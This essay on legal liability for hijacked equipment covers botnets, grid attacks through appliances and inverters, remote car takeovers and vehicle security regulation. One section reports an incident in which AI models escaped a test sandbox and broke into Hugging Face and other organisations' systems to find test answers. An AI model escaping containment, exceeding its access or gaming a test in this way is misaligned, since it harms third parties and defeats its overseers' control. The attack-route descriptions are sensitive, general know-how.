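# Liability for hijacked equipment: routers, vehicles, robots, drones and industrial controllers

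## The proposal to make owners pay for hijacked equipment

Cars, drones, household robots, hospital pumps and water plant controllers now take commands over networks, and they are sometimes hijacked. A hijack means taking control of a device without its owner's consent, whether by software, by radio signal or with stolen credentials. If a hijacked machine injures someone, the hijacker owes the damages. But hijackers are often abroad, anonymous or unable to pay, so a court or legislature must decide whether the victim bears the loss or someone else does, most plausibly the machine's owner, its manufacturer or an insurer. Regulators can also act earlier by keeping insecure products off the market.

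Hijack liability is a rule that makes the owner or operator of hijacked equipment pay for the harm it does. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a version of this rule for machines that an AI takes over. He gave the idea only a few sentences, called it under-explored, and did not specify which machines it should cover. The answer is far from obvious, since a home router and a valve in a chemical plant have little in common beyond a network connection.

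### Buterin's search for someone who can pay

The essay defends "d/acc", Buterin's programme of speeding up technologies that protect people without giving central authorities more power. Critics from the AI safety community had told him this was too slow, and that if very capable AI is only a few years off, governments must also restrain dangerous work. Buterin found the objection compelling and considered which regulation he could support. He distrusted rules tied to current technology. California's SB-1047, a bill aimed at developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train, already looked fragile to him because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. Liability appealed to him because it was a general-purpose tool with no such threshold, although he conceded that it would not restrain militaries.

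Buterin then considered the usual defendants. He started with users, because the user decides what the AI does and because liability near the point of use gives companies less reason to close their source code or put their customers under surveillance. But a user may have little money or be anonymous. Buterin thought people overstated this problem, since the average customer of an AI developer can pay something and will want a product that won't get them sued, but he accepted that somebody with substantial resources must have a reason to be careful. He therefore turned to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it. Both influence how safe a model is, but they are harder to hold liable when anyone can download the model and run it, a problem he considered manageable.

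Buterin's unusual fourth group is the owners or operators of "any equipment that an AI takes over", for example by hacking, on the way to some catastrophically harmful action. He wanted defendants "more guaranteed to be well-resourced". Under English law, an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable for anything, according to *AI liability enters the real world* (2026), a note by the law firm Penningtons on a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. An owner can be identified and sued, and has at least one asset. If owners were liable for a catastrophe, they would have a reason to secure their machines, and an AI trying to cause harm would find fewer machines to take over.

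The wording supports both a broad and a narrow reading, though. "Any equipment" includes a thermostat. But Buterin hoped above all to secure the world's computing and biological infrastructure, which suggests data centres and laboratories and leaves it unclear whether he meant cars or pumps too. "Well-resourced" describes a cloud company but not most router owners. Later in the same essay, he discusses a way of pausing AI hardware worldwide that would apply only to industrial-scale equipment and explicitly exclude consumer laptops. He drew no such line for liability, perhaps because he hadn't got round to it.

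The table shows how much the candidates differ. Consumer IoT means internet-connected household devices, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs a pump, valve or machine.

| Equipment | Typical owner | Worst harm from one device | Who controls the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer IoT: routers, cameras, thermostats | Household | Spying on the household; relaying attacks on others | Manufacturer; the owner sets passwords |
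| Cars | Private person, leasing or rental company | Deaths in the car and on the road | Manufacturer |
| Drones | Hobbyist or business | Death on the ground; collision with an aircraft | Manufacturer; the operator installs updates |
| Home and humanoid robots | Household or business | Serious injury to someone nearby | Manufacturer |
| Medical devices | Hospital or patient | Death of a patient | Manufacturer; the hospital runs the network |
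| PLCs | Utility or industrial company | Explosion, toxic release, loss of water or power | The operator's engineers, on the manufacturer's base software |

Only in the last row does the typical owner employ people who can reprogram the machine.

### What a drafter would have to settle

After choosing which equipment to cover, a legislature would have to define what triggers liability. Under Buterin's proposal, the hijacker must be an AI and the result must be catastrophic. The first condition is hard to justify to victims. A pedestrian hit by a hijacked car has the same injuries whether a person or an AI sent the command, and the owner's precautions (updates, passwords, taking a machine off the internet) are much the same too. The victim would also have to prove that the hijacker was an AI. The second condition has a better rationale, since it spares owners a stream of small claims. But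 an owner deciding whether to spend money on security cannot know which hijack will end in catastrophe, and Buterin set no threshold in deaths or dollars. His wording also covers equipment that an AI takes over in the process of doing harm, which would include a server that only relayed an attack as well as the valve that the attack opened.

Buterin wrote "owners or operators", and for many machines these are different people. The owner holds title, while the operator runs the equipment. Some legal systems add a keeper, the person who has a vehicle at their disposal and bears its costs. The choice of defendant matters for rented servers, for example. The data-centre company owns the server and its customer operates it, and a hijacker with the customer's stolen password looks just like the customer. If the company had to pay, its natural precaution would be to watch its customers more closely,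 which is the kind of surveillance Buterin hoped to avoid by putting liability near the end user.

The next choice is whether to hold owners liable under negligence or strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, explains the difference with dynamite. Blasting is necessary for tunnels and mines, but some debris may land in the wrong place however careful the crew is. American courts therefore class blasting as "ultrahazardous" and make the blaster pay for the harm even when the crew was careful. Most other accidents fall under negligence.

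Under a negligence rule, a court would ask whether the owner had acted reasonably, for example whether a utility had left a controller reachable from the internet or a household had ignored an update for two years. An owner who had taken all sensible precautions would owe nothing, and the victim of a flaw that nobody knew about would get nothing from the owner. Under strict liability, the owner would have to compensate that victim, and the court would not have to decide what counts as good security practice. The effect on owners' behaviour would depend on the machine. People who cannot inspect or change the software in their car can take few precautions, so strict liability would mainly make connected cars more expensive to own. That might push buyers towards safer models, if they could tell which ones were safer.

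Some people who worry about AI catastrophe doubt that strict liability is the right tool, even against AI companies. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that strict liability has serious gaps for highly capable AI, that the case for it often rests on faulty analogies, and that it will struggle politically. The post argues that researchers should instead turn good safety ideas into concrete legal duties. The political objection seems even stronger against a rule aimed at millions of car and router owners.

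### Defendants who cannot pay

All of this assumes that the defendant can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gave the standard analysis of defendants who can't. An individual or firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages it owes. This can leave victims uncompensated, and it also affects how people behave. Shavell (2005) argues that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do will take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often, because the liability they expect is smaller than the harm they should expect.

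Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a hijack that does $10 million of damage, so the expected harm is $10,000 a year. A security service that costs $500 a year would halve the chance. It is worth buying because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm a year. But a strictly liable owner whose entire wealth is $50,000 cannot lose more than that. Their expected payment is $50 a year without the service and $25 with it, so they would spend $500 to save $25. Under strict liability, the service pays for itself only for owners with more than $1 million.

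A negligence rule works somewhat better on these numbers. If a court would count the service as reasonable care, an owner who buys it owes nothing, so the purchase removes the whole expected payment rather than half of it. The break-even point falls to $500,000, but most households are below that too. A large utility is above both figures, so its incentive works more or less as Buterin intended.

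Legislators can try to fix this by requiring owners to hold a minimum level of assets or to carry insurance. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe how careful the customer is, and to reduce it when the insurer cannot. An insurer probably cannot observe how well a household maintains its router. Asset and insurance requirements may also keep people with little money out of activities they should be free to pursue.

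Another problem is that Buterin's rule would apply only to catastrophes, where a defendant's wealth covers the smallest share of the loss. Even rich defendants could not pay the full damages. An essay on AI liability in the magazine Noema gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company that built it, and after a sufficiently bad disaster there might be no working courts to award them. A cloud provider or a power company would be in the same position.

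The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed addressing this problem for AI developers by changing tort law. His proposal, discussed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), would let people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, while there is still somebody to sue and somebody to collect damages. A drafter could apply the idea to hijacked equipment by lowering the threshold from catastrophe to serious injury.

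The last choice, how to divide damages among owners, is also difficult because one hijacker may use thousands of devices at once. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, in practice the richest. If each owner owes only a share, the shares may be too small to be worth suing for.

### The Hugging Face incident

When Buterin wrote, an AI taking over other people's equipment on its own was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own.

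The harm was small. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. No vehicles or industrial equipment were involved, although attackers have separately aimed AI-written tools at industrial controllers. But the first half of Buterin's trigger had been met, and not only at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the models also got into four accounts on four other services, using one as a relay and another to store data. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) adds that Anthropic reviewed its own test records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. An owner who does not know about a hijack cannot act to stop it, so the owner's only defence is precautions taken beforehand.

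If the models had gone on to cause serious harm from those servers, hijack liability would have made Hugging Face a defendant, and perhaps also the owner of the service that the models used as a relay. The argument that followed was in the opposite direction.

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, wanted courts to treat advanced AI like dynamite, making the hosting provider and the model's user jointly and severally liable whatever precautions they took. He conceded that courts have traditionally kept this doctrine for injuries and property damage, and that the July incident involved neither. This objection would not apply to a hijacked car that injured someone. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see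 AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* also reports that negligence is the most likely basis for civil suits, and that each new incident makes it easier to argue that the next was foreseeable.

Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, but the Act generally requires intent, and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI commits the intrusion. Cohen and colleagues think that disabling a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some outside connection could amount to recklessness, which is enough for one of the Act's provisions. One precedent they cite is *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, in which a federal court in Georgia let a claim under the Act go forward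 against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage.

Public authorities also took action against OpenAI. In their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), more than a dozen state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records and said it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California sued on 16 November. The state calls the attack foreseeable, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and seeks $2,500 for each violation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

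*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post prompted by the incident, was the most sweeping proposal of the summer, but even it would not hold the owners of hacked machines liable. It would make whoever deploys a model liable for its acts, under criminal as well as civil law, as if they were the deployer's own. If Anthropic runs its model Claude on Google's hardware, Anthropic would be liable. Axios lists the parties who might share responsibility for an agent's harm as the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user who gave it the task, but not the owner of the computer that the agent broke into. The California Attorney General's office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), went further and objected to the public having to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Buterin's rule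 is more or less meant to make the public bear more of that cost, so that people secure their machines.

Buterin meant owners to pay alongside developers and users, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. His rule matters most when the AI's developer is unknown or unable to pay. OpenAI could pay, and it came forward. But for the five days before it did, Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruder was a commercial model or a freely downloadable one that anybody might have been running.

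## How harm from household devices differs from harm by machines

Hugging Face has staff who monitor its servers, but the owner of a home router usually doesn't monitor it and may not have logged in to it since the day it arrived. Hijackers have been taking over such devices in huge numbers for about a decade. If hijack liability covered "any equipment", households with these devices would make up a large share of the defendants, so routers are a sensible place to start.

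### Building and using a botnet

A botnet is a group of hijacked devices that one operator controls. To build one, the operator runs software that scans the internet for devices that accept connections from strangers. Some of these devices still have their factory password or run old software with a known flaw. *How To Mitigate And Defend Against DDoS Attacks In IoT Devices* (2025) lists these two weaknesses for Mirai, the best-known botnet. The scanning software gets into the vulnerable devices and installs a small program that waits for instructions.

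In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, an operator instructs all the hijacked devices to send traffic to one target at the same moment. The junk traffic fills the target's network connection or occupies its servers, so real visitors can't get through. A hijacked router still provides Wi-Fi, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Some operators demand money to stop, and others sell attacks to customers.

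In 2016, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) measured a peak of 600,000. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of the early infections, so an American or British liability rule would not have reached those owners. In September 2016, 145,000 of the devices sent 1.1 terabits per second to the hosting company OVH and halted its services, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025). A smaller attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website peaked at 623 gigabits per second, but the company protecting the site stopped defending it because of the cost, and the site took four days to come back.

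The botnets of 2025 and 2026 are larger. Akamai, which helps companies withstand such attacks, estimates that the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets used between 1 million and 4 million devices. In November 2025 they launched a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second, nearly 30 times the size of the OVH attack, though it lasted only 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google and its partners dismantled another botnet, XCPE, which had enrolled more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes (Hunt, 2026, *Google Dismantles XCPE Botnet Enrolled in 1.3 Million Boxes*).

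Most efforts to stop botnets come from police and technology companies, not the owners of the devices. Law enforcement agencies dismantled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other large botnets in early 2026. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026), another seller of DDoS protection, counted 251 attacks above 1 terabit per second, down from 805 in the second quarter, and suggested that the police action might be the reason. That explanation fits the timing poorly, because Cloudflare (2026) had earlier reported a sixfold rise between the first and second quarters. New botnets have appeared in any case. In the third quarter, 96% of network-level attacks ended in under ten minutes, so an owner who was warned would rarely have had time to unplug the device.

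### One device's share

Each device in the OVH attack sent an average of about 7.6 megabits per second, roughly what a high-definition video stream uses. Cloudflare puts the traffic needed to overwhelm a server or website at 100 megabits per second, so one of these devices could not have overwhelmed even a small target, although fourteen might have. OVH was a larger target, and the other 144,999 devices would still have taken it down if one owner had secured their camera.

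The financial harm per device is also small. If the attack had cost OVH and its customers $10 million, an equal share would be $69 per device, less than the cost of finding the owner and sending a lawyer's letter. If a router had a 1 in 20 chance each year of joining such an attack, its expected share of the harm would be about $3.50 a year, too little to persuade most people to spend an evening reading the router's manual.

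Court documents cited by Akamai allege that the Aisuru botnet alone issued more than 200,000 attack commands. If each attack had done $1,000 of damage, the total would be $200 million, or $200 for each of a million devices. That is perhaps enough to justify building a safer router, but the victims would be thousands of different businesses, each with a claim against each owner for a fraction of a cent. A small charge on the sale of insecure devices would suit such small, scattered claims better than lawsuits, and the government could collect it from a few hundred companies.

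A victim would also struggle to prove causation. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and it would have happened without any one router. A legislature could drop that test and make every owner jointly and severally liable, but then someone whose old camera contributed one part in 145,000 of an attack could owe $10 million.

None of this applies to a hijacked car that hits a pedestrian. The car can be identified by its number plate, and the injury would not have happened without that car. Even if a hijacker took over a thousand cars at once, each victim could identify the one that hit them. Each car can also do far more harm than a router. If the injury cost $5 million, a chance of only 1 in 1.4 million a year would give the car the same expected harm as the router. Because the car can be traced, a court could apply the rule, but this doesn't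 show that the owner should pay, since most car owners can't change the software.

### Appliances that can unbalance a power grid

High-wattage appliances fall somewhere between routers and cars. An air conditioner that switches on at the wrong time is a nuisance to one household, but a few hundred thousand switching on together can disturb an electricity grid.

Generators must match demand from second to second. When demand jumps, they slow down, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz (cycles per second). Automatic controls then raise output. If the frequency falls too far before output catches up, protective switches disconnect generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. A smaller jump can still overload a line, because the operator has little immediate control over which lines carry the extra power. The overloaded line may disconnect and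 shift its load onto others, which may then overload too.

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated both kinds of failure in *BlackIoT*. To simulate frequency failure, they used a standard nine-node model of the western American grid, where a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. An attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters to cause that rise. But the model's total demand is 315 megawatts, less than one large power station can supply, so these figures are weak evidence about the real western grid.

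Soltan and colleagues used data from the Polish grid to study overloaded lines. At the summer peak of 2008, a 1% rise in demand, equal to about 210,000 air conditioners, caused 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand. People often quote this result without mentioning that, on the 2004 data, the same 1% rise brought down a single line and nobody lost power. Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated cascades might show only the worst case, because they had not fully modelled the controls that stop failures from spreading. They also pointed out that the attacker's devices must all be on the same grid, which makes the task harder than assembling a worldwide botnet like Mirai.

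Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added those controls and ran the attacks on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes. A 1% rise in demand, about 822,000 air conditioners, had no notable effect. A 10% rise, over 8 million air conditioners, made the grid automatically cut off 5% of demand, after which it stabilised. Even a 30% rise did not black out the system, although it split the grid into areas running at different frequencies and required further cuts. The Polish result surprised Huang and colleagues because operators must keep a grid running after its worst single failure, and the sudden loss of a large power station is often a bigger shock than a 1% rise in demand. They concluded that the modelled Polish grid probably did not meet this standard.

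This answer seems convincing for the crude version of the attack, in which the devices are spread evenly over the grid, but it is weaker against a careful attacker. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) confirmed on a New England test grid that evenly spread attacks rarely cause a blackout, but found that attacks aimed at a vulnerable area at the right time succeeded far more often and needed fewer devices. Cardenas worked on both papers, and the later one refines the earlier more than it disputes it. *MaDIoT 2.0* also found that changing how the grid cuts off customers in an emergency, which only the grid operator can do, would lower the attacker's success rate.

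The load an attacker needs depends heavily on the size of the grid. On a model of Britain's grid with demand of about 40 gigawatts, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, found that a sudden extra load of 1,027 megawatts would trigger automatic cuts to customers. With 500 megawatts of fast-responding batteries on the grid, the threshold rose to 1,541 megawatts. At 7 kilowatts per home car charger, that means about 147,000 chargers without the batteries and 220,000 with them. For continental Europe's much bigger grid, *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker would need 2 to 3.5 times the reserve that operators hold for sudden imbalances to move the frequency by 1 hertz. That reserve is about 3 gigawatts, so the attacker would need at least 6.

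Solar inverters may be a more serious problem than appliances. An inverter converts solar panels' output into current the grid can use, so a hijacker can remove supply and disturb the local voltage. Hui (2025), in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, concluded from Australian data that only a carefully planned attack would have a significant effect, but that such an attack would require hijacking only a fairly low share of the country's small solar systems.

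Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, found 66,379 solar devices exposed to the open internet, at least 11,826 of them associated with known flaws. They then simulated the worst a hijacker could do with the 571 exposed and vulnerable devices on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, which together control 41.1 megawatts. In the simulation, voltage fell more than 10% below normal at 18 of the grid's 37 nodes, and 6 of its 89 lines were overloaded. Those conditions can damage equipment and cause outages. The result is an upper bound, and because Oahu's grid is small and isolated, 571 devices wouldn't have the same effect in Texas or Germany.

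The Oahu inverters average 72 kilowatts each, several times a typical home solar system. Many of them probably belong to businesses or manage several installations, which changes the case for owner liability. If an outage there cost $100 million, an equal share would be about $175,000 per inverter. If a blackout on the scale of the Polish simulation cost $1 billion, the share would be about $4,800 per air conditioner. A business with a large solar installation can afford a lawyer and an insurance policy, and it can tell its installer to take the control page off the open internet. The owner of a smart thermostat may not notice the attack, as Soltan and colleagues observed, because a brief change in heating or cooling looks like normal operation. However, the inverter's owner could do little about an attack that went through the manufacturer's servers.

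Equal shares are a bit artificial here, because nobody loses power until the attack exceeds what the grid can absorb. Past that threshold, every device looks equally to blame. The proof problem from the OVH attack therefore returns whenever the attacker has more devices than are needed to cross the threshold.

### What the law asks of makers and owners

Lawmakers in Britain and the European Union have put security duties on manufacturers. Britain's product security regime, in force since April 2024, applies to consumer devices that can connect to the internet or a network. It bans universal default passwords, the weakness that let Mirai spread so easily. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for people who find security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The regime sets no minimum for that period, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short one. Fines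 can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, but excludes cars, medical devices and some other products that have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents affecting their products. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

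The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer may not put a product on the EU market with known exploitable flaws, must ship it with secure default settings, and must fix flaws for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where automatic security updates are suitable, the manufacturer must turn them on by default and let the user opt out. Products sold before that date, including millions of old routers and cameras, are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them.

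Britain is also planning security rules for organisations that control large electrical loads, such as car-charging companies. Maksud and Lakshminarayana suggest using thresholds like theirs to decide which organisations to cover. It is far more practical to regulate one company that can switch 100,000 chargers at once than to regulate 100,000 drivers.

Neither the British regime nor the Cyber Resilience Act requires a household to change a password, install an update or discard a router that no longer receives updates. A victim could still sue the owner for negligence, but would face the difficulties of proof described above. Owners can also turn off automatic updates or keep a device after support ends, and the manufacturer can't fully control either choice. Keeping an unsupported device is probably more common, and it leaves a gap in the rules for inverters, which can stay on a roof long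 after a five-year support period ends. Owner liability might persuade a business to replace an unsupported inverter, but it could persuade a household only if the household knew that support had ended and that somebody might sue.

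## Remote takeover of cars and the UN rules on vehicle security

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars because they have their own security rules. Since 2022, a carmaker that wants approval for a new model in the European Union has had to comply with two United Nations regulations, No. 155 on cyber security and No. 156 on software updates. Both impose duties only on the manufacturer. Whether owners should be liable for a hijacking depends on how a hijacker gets from outside a car to its steering, and whether the owner could stop them.

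### The route to the steering

A modern car can contain hundreds of small computers called electronic control units, with separate units for the brakes, power steering and windows. They exchange short messages over internal networks, usually a type called a CAN bus. Wang, Ning and colleagues explain in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) that these networks typically trust every device connected to them. A correctly formatted steering command may therefore work no matter which computer sent it.

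The hijacker needs a way to put such a command on the right network. An attack usually starts at one of the car's external connections, such as its mobile data link, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, a USB port or the owner's phone app. These mostly lead to the infotainment system, the computer behind the central screen, or to the telematics unit, which handles the mobile connection and receives remote commands such as "unlock". A flaw in either may let the hijacker run their own software on it.

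The next obstacle is the gateway, a computer that passes messages between the internal networks and should block any that the infotainment system has no reason to send. If the filtering is poor, the hijacker's message reaches the steering or brake unit and looks like ordinary traffic. The unit may still have checks, such as accepting parking commands only at low speed.

Carmakers can't simply cut the link between the screen and the steering. Tamás Pentz of PCA Cyber Security, a Hungarian company that tests cars, points out that functions such as parking assistance need both the screen and control of the car (quoted in McManus, 2026, *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*). Security therefore depends heavily on the gateway, which the owner can neither inspect nor change.

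### From the Jeep Cherokee to the Nissan Leaf

Before 2015, critics of car-hacking research mainly objected that the attacker had to tamper with the car beforehand, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible*. That July, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while the journalist Andy Greenberg drove it on a highway. Their commands went through the entertainment system to the steering, brakes and transmission, Fortune (2015) reported. Schneier (2015), in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*, quotes Greenberg's account of pumping a useless brake pedal as the Jeep slid into a ditch. At low speeds the researchers could also kill the engine or slam on the brakes, but they could turn the wheel only when the car was in reverse.

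Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software fix, as Öz recounts in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (2026). The company could correct the flaw in all of them with one software fix, while an owner could have protected only one car. Owners still had a role because someone had to install the fix in each car.

A year later, Miller and Valasek took over a vehicle's acceleration, brakes and steering, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hijack Jeep's Steering, Brakes, Acceleration*. They used a laptop plugged into the car, so this was weaker evidence of remote control than the first demonstration.

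In 2025, PCA, then called PCAutomotive, presented what is probably the most complete recent demonstration of a remote takeover, using a Nissan Leaf built in 2020. The researchers got in through Bluetooth, then set up a lasting connection over the mobile network so they no longer had to be near the car. They could track it, record conversations inside it, and operate its doors, lights and wipers. They could also turn the steering wheel while the car was moving, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). They did not demonstrate control of the brakes.

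*Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov, 2025), the researchers' own account, lists poor filtering between the car's internal networks among the flaws. It also shows how slowly news of the flaws spread. PCAutomotive sent its findings to Nissan in August 2023, and the two companies spent until December discussing how serious the flaws were. Nissan confirmed them in January 2024, but that September Bosch, whose software runs in the infotainment system, told the researchers it had heard nothing from Nissan. The public learned of the attack in spring 2025, about 20 months after Nissan did, and Nissan declined to tell SecurityWeek what countermeasures it had taken. Leaf owners had no reason to take precautions during those months, and it isn't obvious what precautions would have helped afterwards.

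Some attacks do need a mistake by someone in the car. PCA also found PerfektBlue, a Bluetooth flaw that has since been fixed. It let an attacker run any software on a car's infotainment system once a phone had paired with it. The victim had to approve the connection, but PCA told McManus there are several ways to trick people into doing so. A Honda Civic owner found that he could install his own software from a USB stick, and called the flaw "EvilValet" because a parking attendant could do the same.

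Pentz told McManus that most of these flaws appear only in research and that there are no records of criminals carrying out such attacks, either because they lack the technical means or because there is too little money in it. This is less reassuring about the kind of hijacker Buterin had in mind, because an AI trying to cause harm would not need a profit, and AI can supply technical skill. In a survey of automotive software developers this year, 83% thought it likely that vehicles would be significant targets within three years.

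### How many flaws reach the controls

Wang and colleagues provide the best data on how common such flaws are. They ran eight competitions in China between January 2023 and April 2024, in which teams looked for flaws in 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Each team could study one car with the owner's normal access, then had to repeat its attack on another car of the same model without that access. Wang and colleagues confirmed 649 flaws, including some that researchers reported outside the competitions. They found that 38% of these could lead to "control hijacking", which they define as unauthorised control over critical functions such as steering or braking.

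The paper gives the same threat labels to every flaw of the same kind in the same component. The 38% comes from adding up the 247 flaws in categories labelled for control hijacking, 151 of which are in infotainment systems. It does not mean that competitors took control of the steering or brakes 247 times. Only 1.5% of the flaws are in categories linked to driving accidents, and more than half of all the flaws received the lowest risk rating.

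The breakdown also labels none of the 245 cloud-platform flaws as control hijacking, even though carmakers' servers can send commands to cars. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reported a flaw of this kind, since patched, that let hackers start engines as well as unlock cars.

Many of the 649 flaws came from basic oversights, including 75 weak passwords and some known flaws for which patches had existed since 2017. Wang and colleagues blame carmakers for using outdated components to save money. Nine received the highest risk rating, mainly because each affected every car of a brand or model, or more than 300,000 vehicles.

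A Swedish study of 413 publicly reported flaws, which Öz describes, suggests a more modest danger. Only 17 automotive flaws from the study period were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The study cannot show what share of cars a hijacker could take over. Srijita Basu, who co-wrote it, advises owners to keep their software current, use a separate strong password for the car's account and secure any linked phone apps. These precautions take little effort, and a court could reasonably expect owners to take them. But they protect only the outermost connection, and Basu puts the main responsibility on manufacturers and their suppliers.

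### Regulation 155: approval before sale, monitoring afterwards

Type approval is official certification of a product design before it may be sold. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cyber security a condition of type approval for any car, van, lorry or bus with at least one electronic control unit. (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations.)

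A carmaker starts by showing a national approval authority that it has a cyber security management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding risks, testing vehicles, watching for attacks and responding to them. The system must cover development, production and the years after production ends, and it must deal with risks from suppliers. The authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency describes the process in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* and says its auditors also interview people at the company, since they are checking how the organisation works.

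Once it has the certificate, the carmaker can apply for approval of a vehicle type. It must identify the type's critical elements, assess the risks to those elements and the connections between them, introduce proportionate protections, and test whether these work. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the carmaker skipped a threat on the regulation's list or did too little testing.

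Annex 5 lists the threats. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts seven broad groups, divided into 30 narrower ones with 69 methods of attack. The threats include misuse of the carmaker's servers, forged software updates, infected USB sticks and false messages on the internal network. The annex pairs these with protections, some worded more strongly than others. A vehicle "shall" verify that the messages it receives are authentic, but measures to detect malicious messages on the internal network "should be considered", even though a hijacker crosses that network to get from the infotainment system to the steering. The general duty to protect against identified risks may make up for the weak wording if the authority enforces it strictly.

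One threat listed in the annex is that an innocent owner, operator or mechanic is tricked into loading malicious software. The annex requires the manufacturer, not the owner, to guard against this by limiting what each kind of user can do, so that one person's mistake causes less damage. This seems right for PerfektBlue, since a driver who accepts a Bluetooth connection cannot be expected to know that the steering may depend on it.

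After sale, the carmaker must continually monitor vehicles for attacks and new flaws, and deal with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define. At least once a year, the carmaker must report the results to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, which can lead to the loss of the type approvals that depend on it. That seriously threatens the carmaker's future sales, but it does not by itself repair cars already on the road.

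In the EU, these rules have applied to new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and to new vehicles of existing types since 7 July 2024, with later dates for small production runs. If a type first approved before July 2024 could not have been developed under the management system, the manufacturer could instead show that it had "adequately considered" security during development.

Some manufacturers stopped selling older models in the EU because updating them to meet the UN rules was not worth the money. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 sports car in 2024, and Volkswagen had already dropped the small Up. Owner liability would be very unlikely to take such cars off the market, because buyers had no good way to tell that the electronics fell short of the rules. The benefit of the rules is harder to measure, since approval authorities do not count the hijacks prevented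 or the older, less secure cars that people kept because a cheap new model had disappeared.

### Regulation 156: keeping track of updates

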